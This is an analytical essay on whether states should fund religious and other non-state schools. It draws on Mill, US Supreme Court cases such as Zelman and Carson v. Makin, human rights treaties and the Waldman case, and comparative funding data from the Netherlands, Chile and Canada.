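Mill had little sympathy for parental rights. He complained that people talk as though a man's children were literally part of him, and he thought it a "moral crime" to bring a child into the world without a fair prospect of feeding its body and training its mind. He therefore wanted parents to bear the cost of education as far as possible. But he also objected to a general state education, calling it "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another" in whatever way suited those in power, whether a monarch,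 a priesthood or a majority. If state schools existed at all, he wanted them to be one experiment among many, setting an example that kept the others up to standard.

Mill would enforce the duty to educate through yearly public examinations for every child, starting young and adding subjects with age. If a child could not read at the set age, the father might have to pay a moderate fine, or work it off, and send the child to school at his own expense. Beyond basic tools such as languages, the examinations would cover only facts and "positive science", so that governments could not use them to steer opinion. On religion and politics, examiners could ask which churches or authors held an opinion and on what grounds, but not whether it was true. Schools could still teach religion if parents wanted it, and the state would only make sure that children grew up as "instructed churchmen, or instructed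 dissenters".

Under this scheme, the family earning $240,000 would pay the full $18,000, and so would a neighbour with the same income who preferred a secular school. The family earning $60,000 could get help paying for either kind of school. Mill therefore answers the complaint about unequal treatment without giving every family a right to public money.

In *Liberalism and School Choice*, Peter Berkowitz claims Mill as an ally of school choice, and he is right that Mill opposed a state monopoly on schooling. But Mill's scheme, in which parents who can afford school fees pay them, doesn't support equal funding for all parents, and few voters today would accept such fees. Once a country has made common schools free for rich and poor alike, it can't give Mill's answer to a family that is unable to use those schools.

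### Is funding one outlook neutral?

Compared with a state that spends nothing on schools, the couple have lost only their taxes, but compared with one that divides its money among all the schools that meet its standards, they have lost $18,000 a year. Critics of vouchers usually have the first comparison in mind when they say the state has merely declined to help. Pluralists reply that a state that pays for only one outlook already favors that outlook.

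Liberal pluralists often compare schools with churches. Suppose a state taxed everyone to support a single church and let people of other faiths worship elsewhere at their own expense. Nobody would have to attend the official church, but most liberals would still object, even if they were told that the other churches had only been denied a subsidy. First Things' *Disestablishing Our Secular Schools* argues that the common school took over the role of the established church. Horace Mann and his allies wanted it to promote public virtue, and Mann thought that a teacher had a more sacred calling than a minister.

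Michael McConnell used the same comparison in a chapter called "Education Disestablishment", and he gave its history in the Washington Examiner's *School Choice in America* (1998). Before 1830 most American schools were private, and big cities typically gave them grants to teach the poor. Mann's common schools were "nonsectarian", which then meant that they taught a general Protestantism and read the King James Bible. Catholics asked for a share of the money. Governor William Seward of New York supported schools where children would have teachers of their own faith, but his plan failed after a bitter election, and for the first time the state's public money went only to government schools. In the 1870s the proposed Blaine Amendment would have forbidden public funding for religious schools nationwide, while expressly allowing Bible reading in any school. The Senate voted for it 28 to 16, short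 of the two-thirds it needed, but about half the states put similar provisions in their own constitutions.

McConnell had represented supporters of Wisconsin's voucher plan in the Supreme Court, so he was not a neutral historian. He also admits that today's defenders of public schools are not bigots and may have good reasons for a policy that began with bad ones. His main argument doesn't depend on the history. Justice Brennan had described what public schools pass on as "neither theistic nor atheistic, but simply civic and patriotic". McConnell replies that every school worth the name has a viewpoint and that no viewpoint is common to all, so whoever controls the public schools can promote their own at public expense.

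Schools always convey some viewpoint, but some viewpoints have far more support than others. A school that stuck to reading, arithmetic and the Constitution would exclude fewer families than one that held Protestant prayers. The case for funding alternatives is therefore stronger in some times and places than in others, and a state can weaken it by making its own schools less contentious.

The comparison with churches could also be used to argue against public funding for schools. Americans ended their church establishments by making every church support itself, and doing the same with schools would leave many poor children without teachers. McConnell wants families to spend "their fair share of education funding" at the school they choose, so he needs the further premise that the public must pay for every child's schooling. Nearly everyone accepts that premise, and if it holds, funding several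 kinds of school is the obvious way to avoid favouring one.

Stephen Gilles, who criticised Macedo's plans for civic education, makes a related argument about free speech. As *Education Is Speech* recounts, Gilles regards parents' education of their children as a form of speech and argues that subsidising only public schools "pressures parents to conform their child's education to the state's preferred values". On this view, if the state may not order every child into a public school, it should not produce nearly the same result by making the alternatives expensive. The pressure is real for a family that would have to spend 30% of its income on an alternative. But governments also pay for museums and health campaigns without owing money to people who want to spread a different message. Schools are different, again, because children have to go to one.

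### The taxpayer's conscience

A state that funds religious schools makes atheists, and believers of other faiths, pay for teaching they reject. This objection divided the Supreme Court in *Zelman v. Simmons-Harris* in 2002. Cleveland's public schools were among the worst in the country, and Ohio had offered low-income families vouchers for private schools. About 3,700 of more than 75,000 eligible families used them in 1999–2000, and 96% of those chose religious schools. According to Berkowitz, five justices upheld the program because public money reached these schools only through the free choices of parents. Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that the public was paying for the "indoctrination of thousands of grammar school children". Justice Souter cited Thomas Jefferson's bill for religious freedom in Virginia, which condemned making people pay to spread opinions they do not believe.

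The majority's answer explains why the government was not endorsing Catholicism, but it does little to address the objection of a taxpayer who doesn't want to pay for Catholic teaching, because she pays no matter who chooses the school. In 1785 Virginians argued over a proposal to make them contribute to churches of their own choosing, and justices in later cases compared that proposal with aid to religious schools. The National Constitution Center's *The Establishment Clause* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that paying a church to inculcate religion is entirely different from paying a school to provide education.

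That is convincing for a Catholic school's arithmetic lessons but less so for its catechism. Some parents also want such a school because it sets all learning within a religious life, and they cannot easily assure taxpayers that the learning and the religion are separate. A state that paid 60% of the cost could say it was buying the required lessons and leaving parents to buy the rest, but a religious school spends most of its budget on teachers and buildings that serve both purposes.

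A better pluralist reply is that secular schools raise the same problem. A devout taxpayer also has to pay for schools that never mention God, though she may think they teach something false about the world. Otteson, a professor of business ethics at Notre Dame, asks whether people who think government support of religion violates freedom of conscience should also reject government support of education. If one taxpayer's objection were enough to block funding, the state could not fund any schools.

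So taxpayers' consciences give no reason to prefer funding one kind of school to funding many. But by the same reasoning, the Muslim couple cannot complain merely because their taxes support schools they disagree with. Their better argument is that funding only one kind of school is unequal, because some people pay and get no school they can use. If the state funds many kinds, nearly everyone pays for some they dislike but gets one they can use. Even then, an atheist who thinks religious schooling harms children gains little, and a small sect may have too few children to fill a school. In the invented example, the funding for two pupils comes to $18,000, which is not enough to run a school.

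### The case for poor families

Coons and his colleague Stephen Sugarman came to school choice through their work on public school finance. American districts relied heavily on local property taxes, so a poor district could tax at the same rate as a rich one and still raise less. Coons and some of his former students developed a remedy called fiscal neutrality, under which equal tax effort brings equal revenue, whatever a community's property is worth, according to Education Week. The two men won school finance rulings from the California Supreme Court in 1971 and 1977, in *Serrano v. Priest*, according to the education blog NextSteps. Their 1978 book, *Education by Choice*, extended their concern from poor districts to poor families. It proposed scholarships only for students of modest means, according to a later NextSteps article.

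Milton Friedman, by contrast, wanted to give all parents a voucher of the same minimal value, regulate schools lightly and privatize government schools, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The two approaches would divide the same money differently. Suppose a state has $12,000 to spend on the two families in the table, each with two children at a school charging $9,000 per child. Equal vouchers of $3,000 per child would cut each family's bill to $12,000, which is 20% of the smaller income and 5% of the larger. Giving all the money to the poorer family would cut its bill to $6,000, or 10% of its income, and leave the richer family paying $18,000.

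Coons makes the moral argument in First Things' *School Choice as Simple Justice*. Rich parents already choose, either by paying tuition or by buying a house in a suburb with good public schools. Anyone may use a public library, but families have to pay for a house in Beverly Hills to use its public schools. He says the poor are "conscripted" for whatever school the state assigns them. He also regards choosing a school as a kind of speech. He calls children "the books written by the poor," since educated professionals can influence the public through their work, while most parents have to do it through the children they raise.

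This argument covers more people than the burden argument. A mother who objects to the local school because it is dangerous, or teaches mathematics badly, has as good a claim as one who objects on religious grounds. But Coons concludes too quickly that society, by letting the rich choose, has shown it regards parental choice as a social good. States allow many things because they have no right to forbid them. In *Pierce*, the Supreme Court stopped Oregon from closing private schools, but it did not decide that more children should attend them. Coons would do better to start from freedom of conscience. If that freedom matters enough to protect against the law, it is hard to accept a protection that only the well-off can afford to use.

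Amy Gutmann suspects that advocates use arguments about poverty to get vouchers for everyone. According to Berkowitz, she thinks the "inner logic" of voucher proposals leads to equal public financing for all parents, whatever their wealth, rather than to good schools for all children. He replies that a state can aim vouchers at children in failing schools while it improves those schools. Cleveland's program did stop at low-income families, so he is right that a state can limit who gets vouchers. But Gutmann has some reason to suspect the advocates, because Coons's essay in First Things calls for "universal state scholarships".

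Gutmann concedes that if city schools do not improve and the suburbs stay closed to poor families, it will become harder to justify refusing to subsidise private schools that would educate poor children well and without discrimination. Macedo supports voucher experiments in Cleveland and Milwaukee on similar grounds. But this case for vouchers would disappear if city schools became excellent, so it does not help every dissenting family. A Muslim family, for example, would still want a Muslim school.

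Cost is another reason to begin with the poor. Coons says choice has been a good deal for taxpayers because the new schools are cheaper. That can be true when a child leaves a public school, but the state takes on a new expense when it funds a child whose parents already pay tuition. If a hundred families like the Muslim couple were already paying for themselves, full funding would cost the state $1.8 million a year without putting any more children in school. Few poor families can pay tuition now, so a program limited to them would waste much less money this way.

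### An equal share of what the state offers

American constitutional law now recognises part of the claim to equal treatment. *Zelman* allowed states to fund religious schooling through parents' choices but did not require it. In 2017, the Court held that a state could not deny Trinity Lutheran Church a public benefit for which it otherwise qualified "solely because it is a church". McConnell notes that the ruling was limited because a footnote confined it to discrimination based on religious identity and did not address religious uses of the money.

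The Court went further in *Carson v. Makin* in 2022. Maine promises every child a free public education, and in some remote districts it kept that promise by paying tuition at other schools, provided they were not religious. The Court held that this condition violated the free exercise of religion. Parents in Maine gained a right to equal treatment within a program that the state had chosen to create. Justice Breyer suggested in his dissent that the same reasoning would threaten states that pay only for their own schools. The burden argument would have the same effect, but the Court has not gone that far. An American state can still fund only its public schools without violating the Constitution, whatever human rights treaties may require elsewhere.

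## Do human rights treaties require states to fund non-state schools?

Several human rights documents protect parents' choice of education, so pluralists sometimes look to international law for a stronger claim than the American Constitution gives them. None of these documents requires a state to pay for the schools parents choose. But a state that funds some religious schools may not favour one faith over another without good reason, and a Toronto father won a case on that ground in 1999.

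### What the texts protect

| Provision | What it protects | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), Article 26(3) | Parents' "prior right to choose the kind of education" their children get | Voted for it, but it is not a treaty |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), Article 13(3) and (4) | Parents' liberty to choose schools outside the public system, and anyone's liberty to found and run them, subject to minimum standards | Signed in 1977, never ratified |
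| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), Article 18(4) | Parents' liberty to ensure a religious and moral education that fits their convictions | Ratified in 1992 |
| First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights (1952), Article 2 | The right to education, and respect for parents' religious and philosophical convictions in whatever teaching the state takes on | Cannot join, since it is open only to members of the Council of Europe |

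Of the four, only the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) expressly mentions schools outside the public system. Under it, states "recognize" a right to education, with primary schooling compulsory and free to all, and undertake to "have respect for" the liberty of parents to choose other schools. A paper from the United Nations (1998) treats "recognize" and "respect" as the terms that determine the nature and scope of a state's obligations under Article 13. A state can respect a liberty by leaving people alone, but it can't make primary education free without spending money. So states have a duty to spend on education in general, but the liberty to choose another school doesn't oblige them to fund that school.

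A pluralist could try to combine the two duties into a legal version of the burden argument. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interprets Article 13 in *General Comment No. 13* (1999). It says education should be "acceptable" to students and, in appropriate cases, to their parents. If primary schooling must be both free and acceptable, and a devout family cannot accept the common school, the state seems to owe that family a free school of another kind.

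The committee does not draw that conclusion. It allows public schools to teach the general history of religions and ethics if they do so in an "unbiased and objective way". If they teach a particular religion, the state must offer non-discriminatory exemptions or alternatives that accommodate parents' wishes. European judges apply a similar test. In November 2025 the UK Supreme Court found that a Northern Irish school had not taught religion in an objective, critical and pluralistic manner to a girl whose parents did not want her taught that Christianity was absolute truth. Under both approaches, the usual remedy is to change the common school or excuse the child from part of it. This reasoning assumes that a common school can be neutral enough for everyone, which Ebels-Duggan and Wolterstorff deny.

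European governments considered the cost when they accepted the First Protocol. Britain agreed to respect parents' convictions only so far as was compatible with efficient instruction and "the avoidance of unreasonable public expenditure". The Netherlands, which already funded religious schools equally, declared that a state should, if necessary, use financial measures to ensure that parents could exercise their rights. This is good evidence that a government could favour such a duty, but the Dutch had to state it separately because the protocol does not contain it.

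The treaties offer American pluralists less than they offer Europeans. In the interview *What the International Debate Over School Choice Can Teach Us at Home* (Hess, 2026), Berner says that every family should be able to use a school suited to its needs and values, and derives this principle from the civil and political covenant. The United States has ratified that covenant, but with a declaration that stops people from relying on it directly in American courts. The covenant's Article 18(4) also protects only a liberty concerning religious and moral education, and does not mention access to schools. The economic and social covenant is closer to her principle. She correctly calls it "signed by the United States", but the United States has not ratified it and so is not bound to carry out its terms.

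### What states owe once they start paying

In General Comment 13, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that a state has "no obligation to fund" schools set up under Article 13(3) and (4). It added that a state that chooses to fund private schools must do so without discrimination on any prohibited ground, including religion, language and political opinion. General comments do not bind states as treaties do, but lawyers give them considerable weight.

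The European Court of Human Rights had reached much the same position in 1968, in the *Belgian Linguistic* case. Belgium had divided most of its territory into Dutch-speaking and French-speaking regions and subsidised only schools that taught in the language of their region. French-speaking parents in the Dutch-speaking region wanted subsidised French schools. The court held that the right to education does not require states "to establish at their own expense, or to subsidise, education of any particular type". It also held that parents' "philosophical convictions" do not include a preference for a language.

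The court then explained that a state can discriminate even when providing something it has no duty to provide. The Convention does not oblige states to set up courts of appeal, but a state that does so may not bar some people from them without a legitimate reason. Different treatment is lawful if it has an objective and reasonable justification and the means are proportionate to the aim. Belgium's subsidy rules passed this test because they aimed to keep each region in one language and left parents free to run French schools at their own expense. The court ruled against Belgium on one point, by eight votes to seven, because French-language schools in six communes on the edge of Brussels turned away children whose parents lived elsewhere, while the Dutch-language schools there took children from anywhere.

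The court did not treat language as a matter of conscience, so on its own the case would be weak authority against religious parents. But the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, applied the same principle to Northern Ireland in 1978. A father complained that the state paid all the building costs of its own schools but only 85% for voluntary schools, including the interdenominational kind he wanted. Because the owners of voluntary schools kept a good deal of control, the Commission thought it reasonable to ask them for the remaining 15%. A state that funds non-state schools therefore need not fund them as fully as its own.

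The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also allows states to treat public and private schools differently. In *Blom v. Sweden* (1988), a pupil at a Rudolf Steiner school complained that Sweden gave him none of the aid it gave pupils in public schools. The committee found no discrimination, because his school was outside state supervision when he attended and he had chosen it over a public system that was open to him.

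### The Jewish day school in Toronto

Arieh Waldman's complaint was harder for a government to answer. Ontario gives nothing to independent schools, but it fully funds Catholic "separate" schools, which elected Catholic boards run as part of the public system. Waldman sent his sons to a Jewish day school that charged about $14,000 in 1994, and he paid property taxes that supported schools his family did not use. The Supreme Court of Canada had already rejected a similar challenge in *Adler v. Ontario* (1996) because the constitution of 1867 protected Catholic schools in the province.

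Canada relied on that history before the Human Rights Committee. The committee replied that putting a distinction in a constitution does not make it reasonable. The 1867 guarantee had protected a vulnerable Catholic minority, but Canada had not shown that Catholics were still worse off than Jews. Canada also argued that it could treat public schools differently from private ones. The committee noted that only Catholics could have their religious schools inside the public system, and that Waldman had chosen a private school for that reason, not because he wanted a private education.

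The committee found in his favour in November 1999, under the covenant's general guarantee of equality. It asked Canada for a remedy that would eliminate the discrimination, but did not order it to pay for Jewish schools, and repeated that the covenant creates no duty to fund religious schools. The committee cannot enforce its findings, and Ontario answered that it would keep funding Catholic schools and had no plans to fund the others.

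### Funding all or none

Ontario could have complied by extending its funding to other faiths or by ending it for Catholics. Suppose the province pays $9,000 a year for each child in a Catholic school and nothing for a child in a Jewish one. Paying $9,000 for both would end the inequality, but so would paying for neither, even though the Jewish family would then gain nothing. A right against discrimination concerns how people are treated relative to one another, so by itself it does not determine how much funding anyone should get.

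Both remedies are politically possible in principle. Quebec and Newfoundland obtained constitutional amendments in the late 1990s that let them end their denominational school systems. In Ontario, the Progressive Conservatives lost the 2007 election after campaigning to extend public funding to other faith schools.

Funding "all" religious schools does not have to mean funding every group that asks. Martin Scheinin, a member of the committee who agreed with its decision, added that a state may consider whether there is a constant demand for a minority's schools. He thought a fully secular public school would be enough for many religious minorities. Under such a rule, a province could fund a Jewish school with three hundred pupils and refuse to fund a sect's school with four pupils, provided it applies the same threshold to Catholics.

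Funding no religious schools is more contentious, because the province would still fund secular ones. Pluralists regard secular schooling as one outlook among many, so they think this still favors one outlook over others. The UN committees treat secular public schools as open to everyone and compare only the treatment of families who want something else. On their approach, Waldman would have no complaint against a province that offered Jews and Catholics the same secular schools. A pluralist can reject that approach, but she needs the philosophical case against neutrality, because the treaties do not settle the matter.

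In the United States, *Carson v. Makin* bars states that fund private schools from excluding religious ones. There, as under human rights treaties, a government can avoid the duty by funding only its own secular schools.

### Two sets of guiding principles

Two groups of experts have tried to say more precisely what human rights law implies for non-state schools. The first wrote the Abidjan Principles. *A growing consensus on banning profit-making and commercial practices in education* (Fredman, 2022) explains that these principles came out of alarm at the growth of private schooling, which international funders often encouraged. Nine people drafted the text from consultation material, and a conference in Abidjan adopted it on 13 February 2019 (Abidjan Principles, 2019). The second group is writing the Guiding Principles of Educational Pluralism, which it launched in Geneva in June 2026.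 Neither text binds any state.

| | Abidjan Principles | Guiding Principles of Educational Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Final since 2019 | Draft under consultation |
| People responsible | 57 experts adopted the text | About 20 experts, coordinated by Ashley Berner and Ignasi Grau |
| Parents' choice of school | Protected, if schools meet state standards | Protected, with education treated as a joint responsibility of state, families and society |
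| State's main task | To fund and provide free public education | To guarantee access, quality, equity and funding, without having to run every school |
| Public money for non-state schools | Allowed only under strict conditions | Favoured, with the wording still under discussion |

The Abidjan Principles consist of 97 principles grouped under ten overarching ones. The third overarching principle, as reproduced by GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation, requires states to respect the freedom to choose and to found private schools. The Abidjan Principles therefore accept the liberty in Article 13, but they call on states to give priority to free public schools and to fund private ones only if those schools meet a list of conditions.

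UKFIET's article *The Abidjan Principles on private involvement in education* argues that the Principles go well beyond international law. It welcomes the final version's removal of a ban on funding any for-profit operator. But it objects to the implication that states must provide education through a public system, and to the insistence that any funding for private schools be temporary.

The critics have a stronger case against the time limit. General Comment 13 requires that funding not discriminate, but it does not require that funding end. It also warns that the freedom to found schools must not lead to "extreme disparities of educational opportunity", which could justify ending funding in some countries but not a time limit in all of them. The critics' case on public provision is weaker, because the same general comment gives states the principal responsibility for direct provision "in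 most circumstances". A United Nations report on the right to education also recommended implementing the Abidjan Principles in full, citing the underfunding of public schools and the unregulated growth of commercial ones.

The pluralist project starts from a different worry, that only families with money can choose a school. Its two sponsors are OIDEL, a Geneva organisation that promotes freedom of education, and the institute Berner directs at Johns Hopkins. The committee that wrote the first draft includes Joanna DeJong VanHof of Cardus, former education ministers and UN experts. Berner told Hess that the drafters come from different continents and outlooks but "share a firm commitment to educational pluralism". The document is therefore a statement by advocates, and Berner does not expect opponents of public-private partnerships to embrace it.

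The promoters want public money for non-state schools. In Infobae's *Por qué las familias deben volver al centro del debate* (2026), they call it one of two ways to raise academic and civic achievement, along with a shared curriculum rich in knowledge. It is still undecided how firmly the final text will demand this funding. GPEN (2026), a network of Protestant schools, reports that it welcomed the draft at a consultation in Paris on 7 July but wanted the text to strengthen the position of religious schools on matters such as funding.

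The wording on funding came up again in Buenos Aires on 3 November, according to Infobae's *Expertos debatieron en Buenos Aires el vínculo entre pluralismo educativo y democracia* (2026). Participants argued that a variety of schools is not enough if families lack the means to choose among them. They also proposed recognising families as primarily responsible for education while the state guarantees the right to it, and the drafters may revise their third principle as a result. The next meetings are due in Johannesburg in February 2027 and Washington in April, according to Europa Press' *La Universidad Johns Hopkins y OIDEL coordinan la elaboración de los Principios*. After the Buenos Aires meeting, OIDEL's director, Grau, wrote in Ámbito's *Pluralismo educativo, un ADN de la educación en América* that about a year of work remained.

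In the same article, Grau cites the Protocol of San Salvador, a treaty of the Americas that affirms parents' right to choose their children's education and the freedom to found schools. Like Article 13, this supports the first half of the pluralist position but does not establish a right to funding. The project's stated aim is to clarify what human rights law already requires. If the final text includes a duty to fund non-state schools, it will go beyond that law, much as the Abidjan Principles did when they put a time limit on such funding.

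## How common is public funding of many kinds of school?

Human rights law leaves a state free to fund only its own schools, but pluralists say that few states do so. Berner calls pluralism "the democratic norm around the world" and the United States an outlier. In her interview with Hess, she said that more than 80% of national school systems have it, and gave the example of the Netherlands, which funds 36 kinds of school equally. Cardus, which advocates pluralism, makes much the same claim in *Educational Pluralism in International Context* (DeJong VanHof, 2025), a comparison of rich countries.

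According to Berner, Charles Glenn's *The Myth of the Common School* (1988) showed that American public schools once varied with the beliefs of the people they served, until a nativist reaction against Catholic immigrants ended this in the nineteenth century. Zimmerman (2024), in *School, European Style*, a review of Berner's later book, retells her version as a fairy tale with a "Big Bad Public School" as the villain. McConnell's account of the period agrees on the basic facts. But this history only shows that American public schools were once more varied, and the larger claim is about what other countries do now.

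### Where the 80% comes from

In *Examining "privatization" and protecting equal rights*, Berner (2025) attributes the figure to UNESCO's 2021 report on non-state schooling, but gives no page number. The closest match in that report is the finding that in 84% of countries the government aids or subsidises private schools, meaning it has set payments for teachers' salaries, other items such as textbooks, or both. Devex, an international development news site, quotes Sierra Leone's education minister as saying that governments support non-state schools in 171 of 204 countries, which is also 84%.

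A country can pass this test easily. Suppose 95% of children attend state schools and the other 5% attend Catholic schools, where parents pay for everything except textbooks, which the government supplies. That country counts the same as the Netherlands. The test doesn't measure how many pupils attend funded schools or how much of the cost the state covers, and it includes dictatorships as well as democracies. Berner's pluralism requires a country to fund a wide range of schools and set common standards, and a country can pay for some textbooks without doing either.

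Her three models of schooling help to explain how she gets from the figure to the claim. She classes about 20% of the world's systems as common school systems, naming Mexico, Uruguay and Portugal, and thinks hardly any country uses the libertarian model. Nearly every other country therefore counts as pluralist, however little funding it gives to non-state schools.

The United States would probably pass the test too. UNESCO reports that 23 American states offered some form of private school choice, and Berner notes that New York's constitution allows the state to help private schools with transport, technology and security. Advocates have to apply the same test to the United States as to other countries. If this kind of support is enough to make a country pluralist, the United States is not an outlier. A test strict enough to exclude it would probably also exclude many of the countries in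 the 84%.

The figures in Devex show that governments funded at least some faith-based schools in most countries (120 of 204, or 59%). This figure is more useful than the 84% figure for the argument from conscience, because devout families usually want a school with a particular outlook, and a subsidy for a secular private school doesn't give them that. The figures don't show how many faiths benefit in each country.

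### How much do governments pay?

Stricter tests produce lower figures. UNESCO looked at the 68 school systems that took part in the 2018 round of PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds. In 39 of them (57%), at least some pupils attended private schools that got at least 80% of their money from government. Germany was among the 29 where no pupil did, while in Finland every pupil attended a school, public or private, that was funded to that level. These figures are approximate because they come from head teachers' survey answers.

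In 28 of 51 upper-middle- and high-income school systems, most private secondary schools drew at least 80% of their revenue from fees. OECD governments spent an average of $9,515 on each pupil in a public school in 2017 and $6,064 on each pupil in a private one, about 64% as much. Government support varied widely between countries. Canadian governments covered 30% of what private schools spent and 94% of what public schools spent, while Sweden covered everything in both.

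The Cardus study covers 17 of the OECD's 38 members. DeJong VanHof explains that it included only countries that provide some funding for independent schools, so it can't show how common such funding is or support the claim that it is an international norm. The study is more informative about how generous the funding is. Sixteen of the countries pay at least 30% of independent schools' operating costs, but only six, about a third of a favourable sample, pay at least 80%, which rather weakens the advocates' case.

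She also notes that 14 of the 17 countries scored at or above the OECD average in mathematics. She says one can informally observe a correlation between pluralism and achievement, but adds that she has not analysed it. The study gives no reason to think pluralism produced the scores, because it has no matched group of countries without pluralism and the 17 include some of the richest countries in the OECD.

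Other researchers have tried to measure how varied a country's schools are. DeJong VanHof describes an index by Quentin Wodon and colleagues, which adapts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index that economists use for market concentration. In its basic form, one squares each provider's share of the market and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 1, and lower scores mean more variety. In the invented country with 95% of pupils in state schools and 5% in Catholic ones, H is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 0.905. If state, Catholic and Protestant schools each had a third of the pupils, H would be 0.33. The two countries count the same way in the 84% figure, but their H scores are very different. However, the index measures only enrolment, so a country could score well because frustrated parents pay for private schools themselves, which few pluralists would call a success.

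Although most countries fund some non-state schools, most of the world's pupils attend state schools. According to UNESCO, private institutions enrolled about 17% of primary pupils worldwide in 2013 and 26% of secondary pupils in 2014, and the shares have changed little since. These figures include private schools that receive no public money.

### Seven places, seven arrangements

The table shows how much the systems differ. Most of the figures come from UNESCO, and they vary in date and coverage. In Buenos Aires, for example, half of all pupils attend private schools, and three quarters of those pupils, or about 38% of all pupils, are in subsidised ones.

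| Place | Share in funded non-state schools | What the state pays | May these schools charge fees? | Outlooks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About two thirds of pupils | The same as for public schools | Voluntary contributions only | Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Montessori and others |
| Sweden | About 15% of pupils in compulsory schooling | All costs | No | Religious and secular, including for-profit schools |
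| Chile | 53% of pupils in basic education (2015) | The same basic subsidy per pupil as for municipal schools | No, under a 2015 law that took effect in stages | Religious and secular |
| Buenos Aires | About 38% of pupils | Up to the full cost of teachers' and heads' salaries | Some may charge low fees | Religious and secular |
| Canada | Varies by province | 30% of private school spending on average | Yes, at independent schools | Varies by province; Alberta's include Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Islamic |
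| India | 6% of schools are government-aided | Teachers' salaries | Varies by state | Religious and secular |
| Bangladesh | 96% of secondary pupils | Teachers' salaries | Yes | Ordinary secondary schools and Islamic madrasas |

Bangladesh has a far larger share of pupils in funded non-state schools than the Netherlands, but this is because its government runs very few secondary schools and relies on others to run the rest, not because it set out to respect every family's convictions. UNESCO says that non-state schools have been part of the system in some countries for religious and historical reasons, that a few countries adopted school choice as a deliberate reform, and that people in many poorer countries gradually lost trust in the public schools. Pluralists can cite the first group as support for their theory, but the last group is mostly evidence of states failing to provide enough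 good schools.

Chile belongs to the second group. Its military government introduced vouchers for all pupils in 1981, hoping to create a market in schools. Private schools that took vouchers could make a profit and charge parents extra, and the result was marked social segregation. In 2013 the owners of for-profit schools kept an estimated $500 million of public money that they could have spent on education. After years of protest, an elected government raised the voucher for poor children in 2008, and a 2015 law regulated admissions, abolished the extra fees, and required for-profit schools that took public money to become non-profit. Some evaluations suggest that the changes made the system fairer and more effective. Chile counted as a country with subsidised private schools both before and after the changes, so a count of such countries can't distinguish the two systems.

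This example is limited evidence for common schools. UNESCO also reports that in 2018 Chile's schools were about as socially segregated as those in Mexico, one of Berner's examples of a common-school system. Vouchers with extra fees seem to have made segregation worse in Chile, but a country can separate rich and poor children without them.

France is hard to classify. Berner lists it among the pluralist systems, but in an earlier First Things essay, *The Case for Educational Pluralism*, she grouped it to some extent with the United States, as a country whose education system favours a common civic identity without sectarian differences. Both descriptions are reasonable, because French state schools are strictly secular but the state also funds alternatives, including by paying the teachers at many Catholic schools.

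Her lists also include Hong Kong and Singapore, where the government pays for schools run by voluntary organisations. Neither is a good example of a *democratic* norm, and they suggest that a government can let others run schools without giving up much political control.

A country can also have many kinds of school that teach in much the same way. In First Things, Berner points out that England and Wales began to support various schools and teacher-training colleges in the 1830s, yet by the 1920s trainee teachers at all but the Catholic colleges were absorbing the same philosophy of education. The Catholic colleges followed in the 1950s. Ireland and the Netherlands support separate training institutions to prevent this. Her point qualifies her own statistic, because a list of 36 school types doesn't show how much their lessons differ.

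### Settlements, and provinces that abandoned them

Many of the older systems began as political settlements between churches and states. The Dutch system is the best-known example. In the nineteenth century, Dutch liberals wanted religiously neutral public schools, while orthodox Protestants and Catholics wanted their own. An 1878 law raised standards for every school without helping religious schools pay to meet them, and opponents collected some 300,000 signatures against it. Abraham Kuyper, a Calvinist minister who later became prime minister, led the Protestant side. He held that family, church and state each have authority in their own sphere, an idea close to Galston's political pluralism. Protestants and Catholics allied and won partial subsidies in 1889. In 1917 the parties struck a bargain that put into the constitution both equal funding for religious primary schools and the vote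 for all men, which liberals and socialists wanted.

Kuyper's followers had a principle, but they got their money because they also had votes to trade. If many countries adopted such systems to end a quarrel or because they couldn't afford enough state schools, the number of countries that have them is much weaker evidence for pluralism than if each had considered the arguments and chosen it. Settlements also tend to favour the groups they were made for, as Ontario's still favours Catholics.

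Some places have since moved away from church-run schooling. In Newfoundland, churches ran all the publicly funded schools until the 1990s, but separate schools for each denomination were expensive for a small, scattered population. In a 1997 referendum, 73% of voters chose a single system for children of every faith, and the constitutional amendment followed in 1998. Quebec also replaced its Catholic and Protestant school boards with French and English ones in 1998. Although it gave up denominational public schools, it kept subsidising many private schools, some of them religious, so its system remained pluralist in Berner's sense.

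Alberta, by contrast, made school funding less dependent on local property values in the 1990s, supported more kinds of school, and required all pupils to master the same curriculum. Berner calls this a "grand bargain". Some Albertans still oppose public funding for independent schools, and in October 2025 opponents began collecting signatures for a petition to end it.

Other countries have often moved recently towards more funded non-state schooling. According to UNESCO, between 2000 and 2018 enrolment in private schools that got at least half their money from government grew faster than public enrolment in Chile, Hungary, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Newfoundland is therefore not typical, but it shows that a democracy can have church-run schooling for generations and then decide, by a large majority, to educate children together.

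### Would the United States get the same results?

In his review of Berner's 2019 report, Westheimer criticizes her for expecting American schools to improve if the United States copies countries that fund private schools. He does not deny that there are many such countries. Berner cited studies showing that many countries with better PISA results than America fund private schools. Westheimer replies that the studies do not show that the funding caused the results, and that they leave out countries that fund private schools and do worse than America.

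His best objection is that Berner's examples differ from the United States in more than their schools. He compares countries by their Gini index, which is 0 if all families have the same income and 100 if one family has all of it. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands each score 25, Canada and the United Kingdom 32, and the United States 47. Most of Berner's examples also have public health insurance, paid parental leave and stricter rules for private schools. Denmark enrols a much larger share of its poor children in daycare and preschool than the United States does. Choosing a school also takes time, and parents in most of these countries work an average of 210 fewer hours a year than American parents.

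This seriously weakens the claim that pluralism would raise American test scores. A policy that works in a country with little child poverty may only give better-informed families an advantage in a country with a lot of it, and Chile's early experience is consistent with this. But income equality is not enough by itself. By Westheimer's own figures, Pakistan is about as equal as Canada, and nobody would expect their schools to perform alike.

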